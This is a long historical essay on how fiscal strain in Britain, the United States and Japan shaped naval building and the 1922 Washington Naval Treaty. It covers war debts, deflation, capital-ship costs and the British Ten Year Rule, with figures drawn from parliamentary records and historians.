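# Fiscal exhaustion and naval budget cuts in Britain, the United States and Japan, 1919–1922

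## The naval building race of 1919–1921 and the treaty that stopped it

Britain, the United States and Japan had finished the First World War on the same side. Within two years of the Armistice, the Americans and the Japanese were building large new battle fleets, and the British were preparing to follow. The Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921, and on its last day, 6 February 1922, the three countries signed the Five-Power Treaty with France and Italy. They gave up nearly all their unfinished battleships and battle cruisers, and agreed to scrap many existing ships and start almost no new ones for ten years. 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, calls it the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on the great powers.

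### Why navies counted capital ships

Capital ships were battleships and battle cruisers, the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the period. Battle cruisers gave up some armour for speed. For ships not yet built, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. For this purpose, displacement meant the ship's weight with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel.

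Governments measured navies by their capital ships because most admirals expected these ships to decide a war at sea. Walter Long, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), told the House of Commons in March 1920 that his advisers believed "in the end the weight of metal would tell" (Hansard, 1920). Critics were already arguing that aircraft would make the big ship obsolete, but Long replied that the necessary developments had not come yet. The measure was also practical. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, told the conference that a navy's smaller craft ought to keep a reasonable proportion to its capital ships, so capital-ship tonnage could fairly stand for the whole navy.

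The age of a navy's ships mattered about as much as their number. The Battle of Jutland, between the British and German fleets in 1916, changed what designers thought a capital ship needed, and ships designed after it, known as post-Jutland ships, had heavier guns and armour than their predecessors. Leopold Amery, the Admiralty's junior minister, said in August 1921 that a few hours' fighting had been enough to revolutionise ideas (*Naval Estimates*, Papers Past). He was speaking of twelve American ships of over 43,000 tons each, due by 1925. The American battleship *Delaware*, completed in 1910, displaced 20,000 tons.

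### The race

Germany was no longer a competitor in the naval race. German sailors sank most of their own interned fleet in June 1919, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a short history for the US Navy (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022). Britain had halted new capital-ship construction at the Armistice, but the United States and Japan carried on with plans they had begun during the war.

The American programme, which Congress enacted in August 1916, included ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, all less than eight years old. By Hughes's count, the United States had completed only one of its sixteen ships by the autumn of 1921, the *Maryland*, and Japan only one of its sixteen, the *Nagato*. Amery told the Commons in April 1921 that the Japanese programme extended to the financial year 1927–28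 (Hansard, 1921).

The American and Japanese navies regarded each other as the most likely enemy. Britain had no comparable quarrel with either, but its one-power standard, the policy that its navy should be a match for any other single navy, meant it had to keep up with its largest rival. According to an Admiralty answer in Hansard (1921), in 1924 the United States would have 18 capital ships embodying the lessons of the war, Japan 8 and Britain 1. A newspaper forecast of February 1921, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, gave Britain 36 capital ships of all ages in 1924 and the United States 35, but the American ships would displace 1,150,650 tons in all and the British 883,290.

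So Britain began to plan again. In March 1921 Lord Lee, Long's successor, asked for £2.5 million as a first instalment on replacement ships. The Spectator (1921) reported his assurance that the government was not contemplating any programme "in answer to those of any other power". Amery said much the same in August, then gave the House the American and Japanese figures.

In November 1921 the three fleets stood as follows.

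| Capital ships | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 33 | 41 | 20 |
| Of these, post-Jutland | 1 | 1 (in part) | 1 |
| Under construction | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| Ordered or planned, not begun | 0 | 8 | 8 |

These figures follow the lists in the American proposal, plus four further British battleships that the Admiralty had in mind. They slightly overstate British and Japanese strength, because some of the older British ships had already been sent for scrapping and two of Japan's seven ships under construction consisted only of material that the yards had collected. The partly post-Jutland British ship was the battle cruiser *Hood*, whose designers had altered her after the battle.

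Britain's eight planned ships were the least certain to be built. The Admiralty had ordered four battle cruisers a few weeks before the conference and had laid down none of them. Navy General Board, a naval history site, argues that they were bargaining counters the Treasury never meant to fund. Osprey Publishing's *Super Battleships of World War I* also questions whether the Treasury would have paid for the four battleships due to follow. But Amery told the Commons in March 1922 that work on the first four was to have begun within the year and that others would necessarily have followed (Hansard, 1922). As a minister defending his department's estimates, he had reason to say so, but the Commons had been considering funding for the ships since the previous summer.

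### Chronology, 1918–1922

- 11 November 1918: The Armistice ends the fighting, and Britain halts new capital-ship construction.
- 21 June 1919: German crews scuttle most of their fleet at Scapa Flow, in Orkney.
- 28 June 1919: Germany and the Allies sign the Treaty of Versailles.
- August 1919: The British cabinet adopts the Ten Year Rule, an instruction to plan on there being no great war for ten years.
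- 17 March 1920: Long presents the one-power standard to the Commons.
- 1920: The post-war boom breaks, and a slump runs on into 1921.
- Mid-1920: Japan's parliament, the Diet, approves money for the eight-eight fleet.
- November 1920: Warren Harding wins the American presidency.
- December 1920: Senator William Borah introduces a resolution calling for talks with Britain and Japan on cutting naval building.
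- March 1921: Lord Lee asks Parliament for the first instalment on replacement ships.
- July 1921: Borah's call for a conference becomes law as part of the yearly American naval spending act.
- 3 August 1921: Amery submits estimates to the Commons that provide for four new capital ships.
- August 1921: The British government appoints the Geddes committee, under Sir Eric Geddes, to find cuts across all departments.
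- October 1921: The Admiralty orders the four battle cruisers.
- 12 November 1921: The Washington Conference opens, and Hughes makes his offer.
- 13 December 1921: Britain, the United States, Japan and France sign the Four-Power Treaty on their Pacific islands, which is to replace the Anglo-Japanese alliance.
- 15 December 1921: The three largest naval powers announce a bargain on capital ships.
- 6 February 1922: Five powers sign the naval treaty.
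- 10 February 1922: The British government publishes the Geddes committee's first reports.
- 13 February 1922: Britain cancels the four battle cruisers.

### What Hughes proposed

On the opening day of the conference, Hughes listed the ships that each navy should destroy. His speech and the written plan, printed together in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), begin with the failure of the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, which had asked governments to study the limitation of armaments but had not stopped the building. Hughes concluded that nobody could regulate a competition in which each programme provoked the next. He argued that the powers had to end it at once, which meant giving up ships on which they had already spent heavily, and that no country should make this sacrifice alone.

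He proposed first that the United States scrap all 15 of its unfinished capital ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and 15 old battleships, a total of 845,740 tons. Britain would drop its four new battle cruisers and scrap 19 older ships, 583,375 tons in all. Japan would abandon the eight ships it had not begun. It would also scrap the seven under construction and ten old ones, totalling 448,928 tons. The Spectator (1921) put the total to be scrapped at 66 ships, excluding the four British vessels not yet laid down.

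The plan left Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. None of the three would build another for at least ten years, a pause known as the "naval holiday". After that, each could replace ships as they reached twenty years of age, with no new ship over 35,000 tons. The plan limited total replacement tonnage to 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, the 5:5:3 ratio for which the conference is still known.

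Hughes defended the ratio as a reflection of existing strength, in which he included the work already done on unfinished ships. The ratio depended heavily on whether this work was counted. The Japanese delegation at first put the existing ratio of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5, which would have entitled Japan to 70 per cent of the American figure rather than 60. Hughes also asked for limits in the same 5:5:3 proportion on cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers. He proposed no limits on aircraft because a navy could too easily adapt commercial types.

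### What the treaty fixed

Most of the capital-ship plan survived twelve weeks of bargaining. The final text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), contains these figures.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Their listed tonnage | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 221,170 | 182,800 |
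| Ceiling on replacement tonnage | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ceiling on aircraft-carrier tonnage | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty's tonnage ceilings were 5 percent higher than those in Hughes's offer and kept his ratio. Some later accounts, including Somogyi and Blanton's, give the offer's 500,000 and 300,000 tons as the treaty's figures. Britain was allowed more tonnage at first because its ships were older, but its total was to fall to the American level as ships were replaced. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

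The British foreign ministry's official text, FCDO (1924), lists the ships each country had to give up: 15 old battleships and 13 unfinished ships for the United States; 20 completed ships and the four on order for Britain; and ten completed ships, six unfinished and the eight not begun for Japan. In tonnage, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States gave up 771,000, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Owners had to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets within eighteen months after the treaty came into force on 17 August 1923, when the last ratifications reached Washington. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936.

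The building holiday ran for ten years from 12 November 1921, and most of the exceptions to it arose from a dispute over one ship, the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed her among the unfinished vessels to be scrapped, and Japan refused to give her up. Keeping her would give Japan two post-Jutland ships when the United States had one and Britain had only the *Hood*. By 30 November the talks had stalled. Hughes, Arthur Balfour for Britain and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister, worked out a settlement in private meetings from 12 to 14 December. Balfour wanted two ships of the new battle-cruiser design as compensation, but Hughes would not accept ships above 35,000 tons, and Balfour agreed to that limit.

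Under the settlement, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. The United States could finish two more ships, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and would then scrap two old ones. Britain could build two new battleships within the 35,000-ton limit and would scrap four old ships when they were ready. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, was delighted. Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* reports that he said the security would be well worth the added expense, and that the work would prevent some unemployment in the shipyards.

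The treaty also let each power convert two of its condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, as the Americans did with the battle cruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A separate article barred Britain, the United States and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The treaty left out the totals Hughes had proposed for smaller warships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and guns of no more than 8 inches, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, and it put no limit on destroyers or submarines. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report to his government, regretted the lack of any limit on aircraft, which he thought a growing danger to the ships the treaty regulated.

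France and Italy also signed the treaty. Neither had to scrap anything at once, and both could begin building replacements in 1927. Their participation mattered mainly to Britain, which did not want to be the only European navy under limits.

The people who made the treaty gave more than one reason for it. President Harding, welcoming the delegates, appealed to the horror of the war and added that, if finer sentiments failed, "the cold, hard facts of excessive cost" would still be a reason to limit arms. Salmond judged the treaty by the security it provided. The powers may have stopped building because they could not pay, because the war had revolted them, or because the terms suited their security.

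## War debt, the slump and the price of a battle fleet

Whether lack of money explains the treaty depends on how short of money each government was and how much the new ships would have cost. All three treasuries were under strain by 1921, for different reasons. Britain was paying interest on an enormous war debt. The United States had also borrowed heavily, but it had the largest economy of the three, and its wartime allies owed it money. Japan came out of the war richer than it went in, but its boom collapsed in 1920 while the army and navy went on spending.

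### Three treasuries compared

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debt before the war | £650 million, about 25% of yearly output | About $1.2 billion, a few per cent of output | About 60% of output |
| Public debt after the war | £7,829 million, about 130% of output | About $25 billion, roughly a third of output | 21% of output |
| Debt service as a share of spending, 1920–22 | About a third | About 30% | About a tenth (estimate) |
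| Taxes | Income-tax payers up from 1.1 million to 3 million, at more than double the rates | Top rate of income tax up from 7% to 73% | Revenue down from 13.3% of output in 1907–13 to 8.7% in 1919–21 |
| Output in the slump | Down 4.7% in 1921 | Down 8.7% by one estimate | Financial panic in 1920, after which tax revenue stopped growing |
| Prices | Down about 30% from 1920 to 1923 | Consumer prices down 15.8% in the year from June 1920 | Down sharply after the 1920 crash |

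The British debt totals for March 1914 and March 1920 come from a government answer in Hansard (1925). The ratios of debt to output and the size of the slump come from VoxEU's *Walking wounded*, a survey of the British economy after the war. A historical table from O'Reilly puts the yearly cost of the debt at £22.7 million in 1914 and £349.6 million in 1920. The Geddes committee, formally the Committee on National Expenditure (1921), put the ordinary spending of government departments at £603 million for 1921–22. Adding the 1920 debt cost to that spending makes debt service a little over a third of the total. The true share was probably slightly lower, since departments also had special costs left over from the war. The tax figures come from NatWest Group's *Supporting government borrowing, 1914-18*.

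Interest on the American debt cost about $1 billion a year. Mises Wiki's *Depression of 1920–21*, an entry on a free-market reference site, puts the whole federal budget at $3.3 billion in fiscal year 1922. Shizume (2007), in *Sustainability of Public Debt*, puts Japan's debt at 21 per cent of output and central spending other than debt service at 9 per cent. If the whole debt paid 5 per cent, as Japan's war bonds did, interest came to roughly 1 per cent of output.

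The size of the American slump is uncertain, partly because economists had to reconstruct the national accounts later. FEE's *The Depression of 1920-1921* (2021), from another free-market body, cites falls of 8.7 per cent in real output and 31.6 per cent in industrial production. Navy General Board gives a 17 per cent drop in gross domestic product over fourteen months. Romer (1987), in *Gross National Product, 1909-1928*, found the official series far inferior to a less widely used one, and argued that better figures called for a new account of the 1921 depression. The timing is less uncertain. According to *The U.S. Economy in the 1920s*, the contraction began in mid-1920, lasted about a year and gave way to a rapid recovery. The American economy was therefore already recovering when the Washington Conference opened, while Britain's was still in trouble.

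### How falling prices made the debts heavier

A government owes its bondholders a fixed number of pounds or dollars, but its tax receipts rise and fall with wages, profits and prices. If prices fall by a tenth and the government keeps taking the same share of the national income, it collects about a tenth less money but owes its lenders the same amount. Interest then takes a larger share of the budget, even though the government has borrowed nothing new.

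VoxEU sets out the condition for keeping a debt from growing faster than the economy:

b ≥ d × (i − π − g)

Here b is the primary surplus (revenue minus non-interest spending) and d is the debt, both as shares of output. The average interest rate on the debt is i, inflation is π and real output growth is g. When prices fall, π is negative, so subtracting it adds to the burden.

Britain in 1922 shows how large the effect could be. The debt had been 1.47 times output the year before. In 1922 the interest rate was 4.45 per cent, prices fell by 16.05 per cent and output grew by 4.11 per cent. Adding the interest rate to the fall in prices and subtracting growth gives about 16.4 per cent. Multiplied by 1.47, that is 24 per cent of output, the primary surplus Britain would have needed to hold the debt ratio steady. Its actual surplus was 7.4 per cent, which was very large by normal standards, but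 the debt still rose to 1.67 times output. Without the fall in prices, the same surplus would have reduced the ratio.

The deflation was partly deliberate. After the Cunliffe Committee reported in 1919, British governments aimed to return the pound to gold at its pre-war value of $4.86, which meant forcing down prices and wages. Unemployment averaged 11.5 per cent in 1921–22. A stronger pound did help the budget by making dollar debts cheaper to repay, but most of Britain's debt was in pounds.

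Whether lenders gained or lost depended on when they had lent. According to VoxEU, the British price level, taking 1913 as 100, was about 271 in 1920 and about 187 in 1923. A £100 claim on the government from 1920 would therefore buy nearly half as much again in 1923, while a claim from before the war was worth only about half its original value in real terms. The government told Parliament in 1925, according to Hansard, that it could not reliably calculate the real value of the whole debt, because it had converted so many loans into others and had borrowed at so many different price levels.

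The same point applies to the United States, where wholesale prices rose 127 per cent between 1914 and 1920, according to the NBER, an American economic research institute. Equitable Growth's *Is 1920-1921 Relevant and Worth Much Attention?* argues that wartime inflation had already eroded the economy's debts, so the fall in prices could not set off a spiral of defaults. This argument is reasonable for private debts from before the war, but it applies less well to the federal debt, nearly all of which dated from 1917 or later, when prices were already high. A finance minister preparing the 1922 budget also had to compare it with 1920 and 1921, when receipts had been larger and the interest bill much the same.

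### Britain: interest came first

Britain had borrowed on an unprecedented scale. Ellison, Sargent and Scott (2019), in *Funding the Great War and the Beginning of the End for British Hegemony*, calculate that non-interest spending exceeded revenue by a total of 148 per cent of a year's output from 1914 to 1919. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal watchdog, reports in *Long-run drivers of UK government debt* that the debt ratio rose by an average of 23 percentage points a year for five years.

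Under the McKenna rule, named after the Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1915–16, the British government borrowed for most of the war but raised taxes enough to cover peacetime spending, interest and some repayment of debt. *Paying the price for war* describes the aim as limiting the burden on later taxpayers. The rule protected Britain's credit, but it also committed revenue to interest before any department received its money. The Treasury could not cut the debt charge quickly without defaulting or forcing a reduction in interest. When revenue fell, it had to seek savings from the departments, and the navy was one of the largest.

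The ships would have cost little compared with Britain's debt. The debt charge for 1920 was more than four times the total naval estimates for 1921–22. Herbert Asquith, the former prime minister, thought the four battle cruisers of 1921 would cost about £30 million over several years, which was roughly one month's debt charge. Cancelling them could not have solved the debt problem, but it could help ministers with their immediate problem of balancing the next few budgets.

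Part of the debt was also a matter of foreign policy, because Britain had borrowed from the United States. *Debt and Entanglements Between the Wars* (Dabla-Norris, 2019) describes this borrowing and Britain's loans to its own allies. Britain owed the American government a little over $4 billion, about a ninth of the national debt at the pre-war exchange rate, and its allies owed it roughly twice that amount. On paper this made Britain a net creditor among the Allies, but much of what it had lent had gone to Russia, whose new government had repudiated the debt, and France and Italy could not repay their loans soon. In a naval race with the United States, Britain would have been competing with its largest foreign creditor, which expected to be repaid.

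### The United States: debt without exhaustion

The American debt had started much smaller than the British debt but had grown proportionally faster. In 1922 interest took about 30 per cent of the federal budget, a share similar to Britain's. The federal government had barely taxed incomes before 1914, so taxpayers and their representatives had good reason to resent the burden.

The United States had a far stronger economy behind its debt than Britain did. Its debt came to about a third of a year's output, against well over a full year's output in Britain. It had also lent its allies about $10 billion, enough to clear two-fifths of what it owed if they all repaid. They mostly did not, and Dabla-Norris notes that by the early 1930s the loans had in effect become subsidies, though nobody could be sure of that in 1921. It seems fair to say that the United States could have paid for its fleet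 and that the limit was political, since Congress might not keep voting the money to finish the 1916 programme while voters were asking for lower taxes.

### Japan: a small war debt and a large military budget

Japan had gone through its debt crisis a decade earlier. It had paid for the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 largely by borrowing abroad, and until 1914 its chief financial worry was how to repay or refinance those loans. The First World War solved much of the problem, as exports boomed, prices and incomes rose, and the old debt fell from about 60 per cent of output to 21 per cent by the end of 1919.

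The war itself cost Japan comparatively little. Sakamoto (2014), in *War Finance (Japan)*, puts the total at 1,554 million yen, including the Siberian Intervention, in which Japan sent troops into the Russian civil war from August 1918. Per month, this was the cheapest of Japan's modern wars. At first the government paid for it with a budget surplus from earlier austerity and extra tax revenue from the boom. In 1918 and 1919 it also taxed excess profits, charging companies 20 per cent on earnings well above the peacetime average.

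Bonds and loans supplied 61.7 per cent of the revenue of the special account that paid for direct military operations. Sakamoto emphasises how little Japan relied on borrowing, but this share is low only by comparison with Japan's other large wars. In the war with Russia it was 82.4 per cent. Ministries spent another 672 million yen through the ordinary budget, and when this is included, the special account's borrowing paid for about 36 per cent of the total cost. Nearly all of the borrowing came late, as the government sold war bonds to the public eleven times from 1919 onwards, mainly to pay for the Siberian intervention. These were short loans that fell due in one to eight years.

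The borrowing began just as the economy turned down, and tax revenue levelled off after the post-war panic. Hara Takashi, prime minister from September 1918 until his murder in November 1921, led a party that favoured public spending and did not want to cut it. Shizume calculates that military spending took 5.7 per cent of output in 1919–21, up from 4.6 per cent during the war years. Total spending, excluding debt service, was 9 per cent of output, so the army and navy accounted for more than 60 per cent of it. Revenue was 8.7 per cent of output, which left the budget in deficit even before interest payments. The heaviest years of construction on the eight-eight fleet were still to come.

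The armed services were themselves the main pressure on Japan's budget, whereas in Britain debt from earlier borrowing left less money for the navy. An agreement to stop building ships would therefore relieve Japan's budget much more directly than Britain's.

### What one ship cost

Before the war, Britain's most powerful dreadnoughts (the big-gun battleships that followed HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906) cost around £2.5 million each. The July 1919 newspaper article *Cost of Warships* (Papers Past) gives this as the average for the 27,500-ton *Queen Elizabeth* class, or about £90 a ton. It estimates that building one in 1919 would cost about £4.5 million.

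| Ship | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Queen Elizabeth* class battleship | £2.5 million | Average, about 1914 |
| The same ship at 1919 prices | About £4.5 million | Press estimate |
| Battle cruiser *Hood*, completed 1920 | £6.03 million | Admiralty estimate of 1919, with guns, ammunition and stores |
| *Hood*, final figure | £5.70 million | Admiralty figure given in 1934 |
| Battle cruiser of the 1921 design | £6 million to £9 million | Outside estimates |
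| Battleship *Rodney*, completed 1927 | £6.15 million | Admiralty figure given in 1934 |

The *Hood*'s price depends on what one includes. Walter Long told the Commons on 18 November 1919 that she would cost £5,025,000 without guns, ammunition and stores (Hansard, 1919), and the next day he gave £6,025,000 with them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Royal Navy's Ill-Fated Symbol* still gives the higher figure as the ship's actual cost, although the Admiralty later put it at £5,698,946 (Hansard, 1934).

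The public was shocked all the same. A naval journal, quoted in Papers Past's *Her Great Cost* in May 1920, blamed the general rise in shipbuilding costs, not an especially expensive design. This was about half right, because the ship's size and shipbuilding prices contributed roughly equally. The *Hood* displaced 42,100 tons, according to MaritimeQuest's *HMS Hood (1918)*, about one and a half times as much as a *Queen Elizabeth*. Her final price was about £135 a ton, about one and a half times the pre-war rate. The slump could be expected to reduce shipbuilding prices in time, but it would not affect the growth in size.

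Britain never built the battle cruisers designed in 1921, so they have no final price. In May of that year Leopold Amery declined to publish the Admiralty's estimate until the builders had tendered for the work (Hansard, 1921). He later said he hoped each ship would cost no more than the *Hood*, according to The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921). Few in the debate of 3 August seem to have believed it. Asquith expected £6 million or £7 million each, "possibly more", arguing that the ships were improvements on the *Hood* and that wages and the price of materials had risen since work on her began. His total became the headline of Papers Past's *Thirty Millions*. A Labour member suggested seven, eight or even nine million a ship. The higher guesses may have been closer, since Navy General Board reports an Admiralty programme of eight ships at £75 million, or more than £9 million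 each.

### Paying by instalments

Each year Parliament voted only what the Admiralty expected to pay the builders in that year. A capital ship took about three years to build after the Admiralty signed the contract, and the first payment was always small. In August 1921 Amery assigned £2,076,000 of the £2.5 million that Lord Lee had requested to the four battle cruisers, and most of the rest to a minelayer and an experimental submarine. The Commons was therefore approving 7 per cent of the battle cruisers' cost, based on Asquith's total of £30 million.

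The Labour member called this a token vote and asked Amery "how much battleship he is going to get" for the money. He thought the House was signing a blank cheque. The next year's figures partly support him. According to the Committee on National Expenditure, the Admiralty wanted £11,816,000 for the same four ships in 1922–23, nearly six times the first instalment. At least £16 million would have remained to be paid in later years.

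The instalments would also have overlapped, which the first year's request would not have shown. Rear-Admiral Murray Sueter, a submarine and aviation pioneer who had become a member of Parliament, warned that the Admiralty would want four more ships in each of the next three years. If it began four ships every year at £30 million per group, the yearly payments would climb to £30 million, more than a third of the naval estimates for 1921–22.

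Warships were paid for in instalments, so a government lost little by cancelling them early. When Britain cancelled three sisters of the *Hood* at the end of the war, it agreed to pay the builders for the work done plus a reasonable profit, as Long explained in Hansard. In November 1921 Britain had only just placed its new orders and would lose very little by cancelling them. The United States had been building for two or three years, so it had already spent much of the money and would save only what was left.

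### Crews, fuel and docks

Warships were expensive to run as well as to build. The Admiralty estimated in 1919 that keeping the *Hood* in full commission would cost £539,000 a year. By 1928, after the general fall in prices and wages, this had dropped to £313,000. Hansard gives the breakdown: £160,000 for pay, £40,000 for food and clothing, £32,500 for repairs and £80,600 for other maintenance. Nearly two-thirds of the total went on her crew of more than 1,300 men, and it excluded any provision for their pensions. Even at the lower rate, twenty years of service would cost £6.3 million, more than the ship herself.

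The *Hood* burned oil. Britain mined its own coal but had to import oil and keep reserves wherever the fleet might need to operate. The breakdown for 1928 does not show fuel separately. Storage tanks and reserve stocks served the whole fleet, so their cost would not have appeared in the price of any one ship.

Large ships also needed large building and repair facilities. In August 1921 no slipway in the government's own dockyards could take a ship of the *Hood*'s size. Amery said that lengthening one at Devonport would cost £350,000 and take 20 months, and that lengthening one at Portsmouth would cost £650,000 and take 24. He chose to have all four ships built by private firms, which had at least six suitable slips ready, and to postpone spending the £1 million on the dockyards.

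Repair docks were a more serious problem because the Admiralty had designed the new ships to fit its existing docks, which were in the wrong places for a war in the Pacific. According to Hansard, a member who supported the programme and was connected with an armaments firm told Parliament that the only British dock outside the United Kingdom that could take even the *Hood* was at Quebec, where it was strategically useless. Sueter guessed that new bases, floating docks and supporting craft would cost another £100 million, the same as the 16 capital ships he expected the Admiralty to want. He opposed the ships and had no reason to keep his estimate low, but both men agreed that the programme would cost more than the ships themselves.

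### The yearly cost of keeping a fleet modern

A navy that wants to stay the same size has to keep replacing its ships. If it keeps N ships and replaces each one after L years, then on average N ÷ L ships fall due every year. If each costs P, the yearly building cost is:

yearly building cost = number of ships × price ÷ service life

In the debate of August 1921, Sueter said that the Admiralty planned to keep 16 battleships in commission and to replace them all. Asquith put the cost of a ship at up to £7 million. The yearly cost of replacement would also depend on how long each ship lasted.

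| Service life | Ships replaced each year | Yearly building cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.8 | £5.6 million |
| 15 years | 1.1 | £7.5 million |
| 10 years | 1.6 | £11.2 million |
| 8 years | 2 | £14.0 million |

The treaty would later allow ships to be replaced at twenty years. The Labour member estimated that a capital ship stayed useful for eight years, and he suspected that the count should begin with the design rather than the launch. Japan's eight-eight plan also set an age limit of eight years. Cutting the service life from twenty years to eight multiplies the building bill by two and a half for a fleet of the same size, but hardly changes running costs. At the 1919 estimate for the *Hood*, 16 ships would cost £8.6 million a year to man and maintain.

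Steel hulls could last much longer than eight years, but a ship's useful life was shortened when another navy built a better one, so each country's building programme raised the others' replacement costs. The Committee on National Expenditure also saw a domestic cause in spending on research and experiment, which had grown several times over since 1914. The committee thought this inevitably tempted technical advisers to declare equipment obsolete sooner. But it accepted the Admiralty's central point that no amount of money spent on keeping older ships in service would make them a match for post-Jutland ships eight years later.

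The formula assumes that the ages of a navy's ships are evenly spread. In 1921 they were not, because Jutland had made almost the entire British fleet out of date at once. Sueter forecast 16 new ships over three or four years at about £100 million. That is at least £25 million a year, more than four times the steady rate for ships that last twenty years. Little building should have been needed afterwards, unless another country introduced a better design in the meantime. The formula also assumes a constant price, but the price of a British capital ship had more than doubled between the *Queen Elizabeth* class and the *Hood*.

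The treaty restrained the number of battleships, how often they were replaced and, indirectly, their price. Its replacement schedule, reproduced by ibiblio, would have left Britain with 15 post-Jutland ships by 1941. Ships had to serve for at least 20 years, and the schedule kept several of the older ones for 21 to 24. The treaty did not regulate prices, but its limits on displacement and guns restrained the growth in size that had done much to raise them. Ships remained expensive. The *Rodney*, one of the two battleships that Britain built under the treaty, was smaller than the *Hood* and was finished after years of falling prices, yet she cost about £450,000 more. Replacing fifteen ships at her price every twenty years would cost an average of £4.6 million a year.

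## The Ten Year Rule and British naval spending, 1919–1921

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the navy, army and air force to plan on ten years without a great war. In October 1921 the same prime minister's government ordered four battle cruisers, at £6 million or more each. Lack of money explains the first decision much better than the second. Between the two decisions, ministers argued over whether battleships were still useful and whether Britain could accept a weaker navy than that of the United States.

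### How the navy got its money

The British financial year began on 1 April. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), a study of the cabinet and Admiralty records, describes the usual timetable for the naval estimates. The Admiralty started work on them early in the previous summer and sent them to the Treasury in December. The cabinet discussed them in January, and the First Lord presented them to the Commons early in March.

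Parliament granted the navy's money under separate Votes. Vote A set the maximum number of men the navy could employ, Vote 1 covered their wages, and Vote 8 covered shipbuilding and repairs. A member who disliked a policy could propose a small cut in one of the Votes and use the motion to open a debate on it. According to Hansard, Major-General Seely did this on 18 March 1920, moving to reduce the navy by 100 men before turning to the subject he wanted to raise.

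The harder bargaining took place before Parliament saw any figures. Lloyd George found the full cabinet unwieldy and settled much of the spending in a Finance Committee of a few senior ministers. From August 1919, according to Gamble, departments also had to justify their spending to Treasury officials, a system known as Treasury control. The Treasury thought the armed services were the best place to save. In September 1919 its officials put spending on the services at £503 million out of a total of £1,490 million, and forecast a deficit of £250 million. They claimed to see no outside threat "comparable in gravity to the financial danger".

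During the war the navy drew on an unlimited vote of credit, which expired on 31 March 1919. For the following financial year the Admiralty produced three spending totals: £149 million in March, £171 million in July and £158 million in the autumn. The Commons debated the last of these on 10 December, more than eight months into the year it covered.

### The instruction of August 1919

The July figure provoked the quarrel that led to the Ten Year Rule. It was more than three times the highest pre-war estimate, and Walter Long, the First Lord, had to explain it to his colleagues. According to Gamble, Long attributed £75 million to war costs that would not recur and £45 million to pay increases that the cabinet had already approved. This left about £51 million, roughly what the whole navy had cost before the war. Long was implying that he ran the fleet on its old budget, but the comparison slightly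 favoured the Admiralty because sailors' pay was a normal cost of running the navy.

Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, answered that only the United States and Japan had navies strong enough to threaten Britain, and that more British ships could safely go into reserve. He wanted to cut the estimates by £110 million. Sir Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, then gave Lloyd George a paper on national policy. Hankey thought war with the United States "almost unthinkable" and in any case unwinnable, and he saw no other serious danger nearby. He therefore advised cutting military spending as far as safety allowed. But he did not want the navy to fall below the American one, in case a hostile president used the advantage to put pressure on Britain, so he proposed persuading the Americans to cut as well.

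Lloyd George, Chamberlain, Andrew Bonar Law, Lord Milner and Hankey attended the Finance Committee meeting on 11 August, but nobody from the navy did. The ministers told the services to assume that "no great war is to be anticipated within the next ten years". They also set a target of £135 million a year for the three services together, including £60 million for the navy. The next day Long sent the cabinet a paper asking, among other things, how long the navy could count on being free from war with a great power.

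The War Cabinet answered on 15 August by telling the services to revise their estimates on the assumption that Britain would not be "engaged in any great war during the next ten years". International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*, a teaching page, gives a further clause, that "no Expeditionary Force is required for this purpose", which mattered mainly to the army. The cabinet also confirmed the £60 million limit, ruled out new naval construction, and forbade any change to the pre-war standard for the navy's size without its approval.

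Under the instruction, a service preparing its estimates could not justify ships, stores or reserves by citing the risk of a great war before 1929. Each service still had to carry out its peacetime duties and allow for expanding its trained units in an emergency, as the prime minister repeated to the Commons in February 1924 (Hansard). The ten years at first ran from a fixed date. A question in Hansard for March 1923 describes them as "10 years from 1919", and the prime minister of the day replied that the instruction was still in force. In 1928 the government made the period start afresh each day until further notice.

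The admirals took the rule seriously at first. On 18 August 1919 the Board of Admiralty concluded that it would need no new building programme for six years, presumably because ships begun in 1925 could be ready by 1929. It also agreed to stop work on every ship not due for completion before November.

### Who proposed it

Gamble attributes the ten-year assumption to the Finance Committee as a whole, without singling out a member. Silverman (1971), in *The Ten Year Rule*, likewise treats it as an initiative of the War Cabinet. The best-supported view is therefore that it came from a handful of ministers around Lloyd George, including the Chancellor and his immediate predecessor.

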